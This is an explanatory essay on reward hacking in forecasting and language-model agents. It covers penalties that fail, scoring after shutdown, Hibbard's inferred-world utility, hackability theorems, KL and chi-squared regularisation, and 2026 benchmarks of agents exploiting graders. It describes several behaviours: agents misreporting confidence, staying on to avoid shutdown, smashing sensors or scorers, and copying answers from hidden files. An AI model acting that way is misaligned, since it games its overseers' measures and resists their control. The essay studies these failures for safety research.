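None of the three penalties makes forecasting the rain the agent's best option. If the agent is penalised for stopping, it goes to the dark room. If it is penalised for confident forecasts, it still goes to the dark room but misreports its confidence, because the penalty depends on the report and the score is therefore no longer proper. If it is penalised for dull observations, it does best by tossing a biased coin whose entropy is just above the threshold.

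A smooth penalty doesn't help either. If the agent gets a bonus of β for each unit of entropy in what it observes, its honest expected total is (β − 1) times the entropy. It looks for darkness when β is below 1 and for static when β is above 1. (Paying for information gain avoids this but has the problems described earlier.)

According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, when a designer penalises the strategy a search has settled on, the next best strategy is often the most similar one that avoids the penalty. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and penalise it for giving them heroin, so it gives them cocaine instead. When they penalise it for giving people any drug on a list, it plans to invent a new one. As they add more penalties, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people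 to administer it. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of the next option, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch will keep working.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem: the system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, it must have too many options for anyone to list, and its designers must lack an exact description of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly. Much the same is true of a pure forecaster, because a proper score defines an honest report exactly. Once the forecaster can act, the designer must also specify which changes to the world are acceptable, which no scoring rule does.

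A commenter on the entry replied that probably nobody will build a system that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, because the approach looks "totally doomed". This objection is more about what designers will do than about whether such patches would work. Another commenter, responding to *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, pointed out that people who patch chatbots know the system well enough to write fairly general patches and to recognise when they should fix the model instead.

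Newer methods try to learn what to penalise. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a language model's reward into a clean part and a part associated with reward hacking. The designer can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part, or cap the hacking part with a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds the cap. This covers more than a list of forbidden acts, but the learned hacking part still has to respond to new degenerate strategies. If it was learned from agents that stay in dark rooms, it might not respond to an agent that tosses a coin.

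### Scoring the world after the agent has stopped

The designer can score the agent for the steps it misses instead of penalising it for stopping. After the agent stops, an automatic scorer keeps comparing its last forecast with events. Stopping then no longer avoids any surprisal, so the designer doesn't need to choose K.

Suppose an agent has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it watches 100 tosses, it expects a total log score of −35.3, because it soon learns which kind of coin it has. If it stops before the first toss, its forecast of 75% heads applies to all 100, and it expects −56.2. Stopping lowers its expected score by 20.9 because it misses the chance to learn. If it already knows which kind of coin it has, it is indifferent to stopping, so its operators could switch it off without resistance.

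Even the difference of 20.9 disappears if the agent can leave behind a joint forecast for the whole series. That forecast would give slightly more than half the probability to 100 heads in a row. The agent then expects a score of −35.3 whether it stays or goes, because successive log scores add up to the score of a joint forecast.

An agent that can act still gains by loading the coin before it stops. If keeping the outcome predictable takes continued work, the agent also gains by staying on. For example, an agent that seeds clouds every day to keep rain certain would lose 61.1 nats of expected log score over 100 days if it let the operators switch it off and the chance of rain went back to 70%.

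The scorer also needs its own sensors. If the scorer relies on the agent's camera, the agent can smash the camera and forecast black frames forever, for a total score of 0. The agent could also destroy the scorer, and if missing outcomes then count as 0, the agent again has an incentive to stop.

### Utility over an inferred world

A proposal from 2012 would remove the advantage of smashing the camera. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, defines an agent's utility over the state of the world that it infers, instead of over the observations it receives:

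u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q) u₀(h, z)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, q is the model the agent has learned from experience, z is a possible history of the world's hidden states, and u₀ is the value of z.

Let u₀ be the log score of the agent's forecast for how a hidden coin has landed. If the agent covers its camera, it remembers doing so, and under its model the black picture is no evidence about the coin. It therefore still gives heads 50% and expects a score of −0.693. If it looks, it expects a score of 0. Hibbard notes that the agents that used Ring and Orseau's delusion box had utility functions that depended only on observations and ignored the agent's part in producing them.

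The agent has a reason to keep looking because observations sharpen its probabilities. Hibbard adds that this applies only in a world with some randomness. Once an agent has learned how a deterministic world works, it can predict the hidden states without looking.

The proposal doesn't stop the agent from making the real world simpler. If the agent swaps in a two-headed coin, its model correctly predicts that the coin will land heads, and its forecast gets a log score of 0, the maximum.

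Such a utility function also depends on the quality of the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. If agents may change their policy over time, any two models that rank policies differently contain such a reversal, unless one model assigns every policy the same value. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the harm from these reversals stays below a chosen limit.

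Hibbard found a similar weakness in a utility function based on people's satisfaction. The agent would alter people's values to make them easier to satisfy. He therefore has the agent judge future events by the values people held at the start. It also counts only the people alive then, so it has no reason to create new people who are easily pleased. A comparable fix for a forecasting agent would score its forecasts against what would have happened without its interference, which no sensor can measure.

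One part of the design is immune to all this. Before any agent acts on the model, a separate system chooses the program q that maximises

P(h|q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

The logarithm of this expression is the log score of the recorded history minus 1.39 for each bit of the program, so the system is a log-score maximiser. But other agents have already collected the history, so the system cannot make it easier to predict. Hibbard proves that the system will report the best model and take no unintended actions.

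### Giving the agent a job

The designer can also add a reward for useful work, as some developers did with the weight for correct answers. Suppose a robot runs a hotel and gets W points a day for running it perfectly, plus its log score. When every room is open, it loses 12 points a day to surprisal from the guests. If it closes half the rooms, the hotel is 60% as useful, but the robot loses only 5 points a day to surprisal.

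| Weight on the task | Expected total, all rooms open | Expected total, half the rooms closed |
|---|---|---|
| W = 10 | −2 | 1 |
| W = 20 | 8 | 7 |

The robot keeps the rooms open only if 0.4W is greater than 7, so the weight W must be above 17.5. A busier hotel would need a larger weight. Since the log score has no lower bound, no single W is large enough for every hotel, although clipping helps here too.

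As W grows, the robot's behaviour depends less on the log score and more on how well the designer has defined "running the hotel". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) studies how accurate such a definition has to be. It compares the proxy reward the agent maximises with the true reward the designer cares about, and calls the pair hackable if changing the policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

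In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no change raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

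This robot has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stricter result for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the agent can adjust some policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally.

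This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, there is always some change in those frequencies that raises one sum and lowers the other, and the open set gives the agent room to make that change.

The patched log score provides an example. With the last set of fines in the earlier table and a further 0.2 for each coin toss, the rain scores −0.61 a day, the coin −0.70 and the dark room −1. Suppose the true value is 1 for a day of rain forecasts and 0 for anything else. If the agent has to stick to one activity, the proxy never reverses the true ranking. But if it can divide its time, spending 40% of its days on rain and 60% on the coin scores −0.66 a day, while spending half on rain and half in the dark room scores −0.81. The proxy ranks the first plan higher, although it includes fewer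 days of rain forecasts.

Yet the agent maximises this hackable proxy by forecasting rain every day, which is what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. But they also show that the theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies whose proxy value is within a small margin of the maximum.

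For finite sets of policies, they proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this second theorem is missing a condition, because it fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. The correction is minor and doesn't affect the stricter result.

Both theorems assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The log score of an agent that keeps learning depends on everything it has seen, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. They do apply to simplified cases like the rain and the coin, where each activity has a fixed expected score.

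### Staying close to a trusted policy

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the agent's policies or limiting how hard it optimises. Developers of language models commonly do this by starting from a trusted model and subtracting a penalty of β times the KL divergence from it. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the idea to image generators, gives the formula for the best policy:

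new probability of x ∝ trusted probability of x × exp(reward of x / β)

Suppose the trusted policy forecasts rain 99% of the time and moves to the dark room 1% of the time, and these options earn total scores of −61.1 and 0 respectively. The probability of the dark room rises to only 1.8% with β = 100, but to 82% with β = 10. If the trusted policy gives two options the same probability, only the proxy reward determines which becomes more likely.

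Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which staying close guarantees an improvement. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the situations that this policy encounters. They say reward hacking has occurred if the agent, after optimising the proxy, does worse than the base policy by the true reward. They then prove that

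true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. The χ² divergence measures how far the states and actions the agent encounters differ from those of the base policy, and it penalises rare ones much more heavily than KL divergence does. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, which guarantees nothing.

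The theorem covers only agents that limit themselves to actions the base policy sometimes takes. It also assumes the positive correlation, which a log score may not have. For example, a trusted forecaster scores lowest on its hardest questions, which may also be the ones where its work is most valuable.

Penalties on language models usually compare only the model's actions with those of a base policy, which can miss slow drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. An agent that turned very slightly towards a dark room at each step could drift in the same way.

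Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of closeness. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Close in actions (KL) | Close in states and actions (χ²) | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
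| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the last task, the robot can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered and the proxy reward is high. The sprinkler is a simple delusion box. The χ² penalty kept the robot watering tomatoes instead. The results use the best penalty weight for each method, and a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to estimate that weight. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty recovered only a small part of the possible improvement.

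Another way to meet this standard is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising its repaired reward can't make the agent do worse than the base policy, which is a weaker guarantee than unhackability.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

The trusted policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and an agent can stay close to this model while doing things the people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this happens with an idealised Bayesian imitator. One of the imitator's hypotheses is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then switch to maximising the agent's reward. No data from before the event can rule this out. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight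 of the one without the switch. The agent can then adopt the new behaviour for a one-off KL penalty of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues.

Another experiment used a real language model, Mixtral, as a teacher that got a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens. With a budget of 20, it used much of the budget early on to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then used little more. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. With a budget of 10, the agent switched to silence only some of the time.

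A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the imitation. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the original teacher above the budget-20 one in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The reward was also based on sentiment, so the experiment doesn't show what a log-scored agent would do.

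One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives an action 30% and another gives it 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, the penalty for departing from this imitator is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the real trusted policy would be. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator, so there are no experiments with it.

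### How often agents exploit their scores

Recent tests of language-model agents measure attempts to exploit a grader, which is related to making the world predictable but is a different problem. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could still be a few per cent. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

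In one task, a model was supposed to search a large log file but instead copied the answers from a hidden file it had found. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same model solved the task honestly. Simple changes like this cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, without reducing task success. Training alone was less reliable, because models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

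*BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded attempts (69%), a much higher figure. The agents did legitimate work before they exploited anything, so a check at the start or a check of the final answer would have missed it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole didn't predict how it would respond to another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating such figures as general rates, since they depend on the tasks and on the software around the model. It recommends that researchers also report whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.
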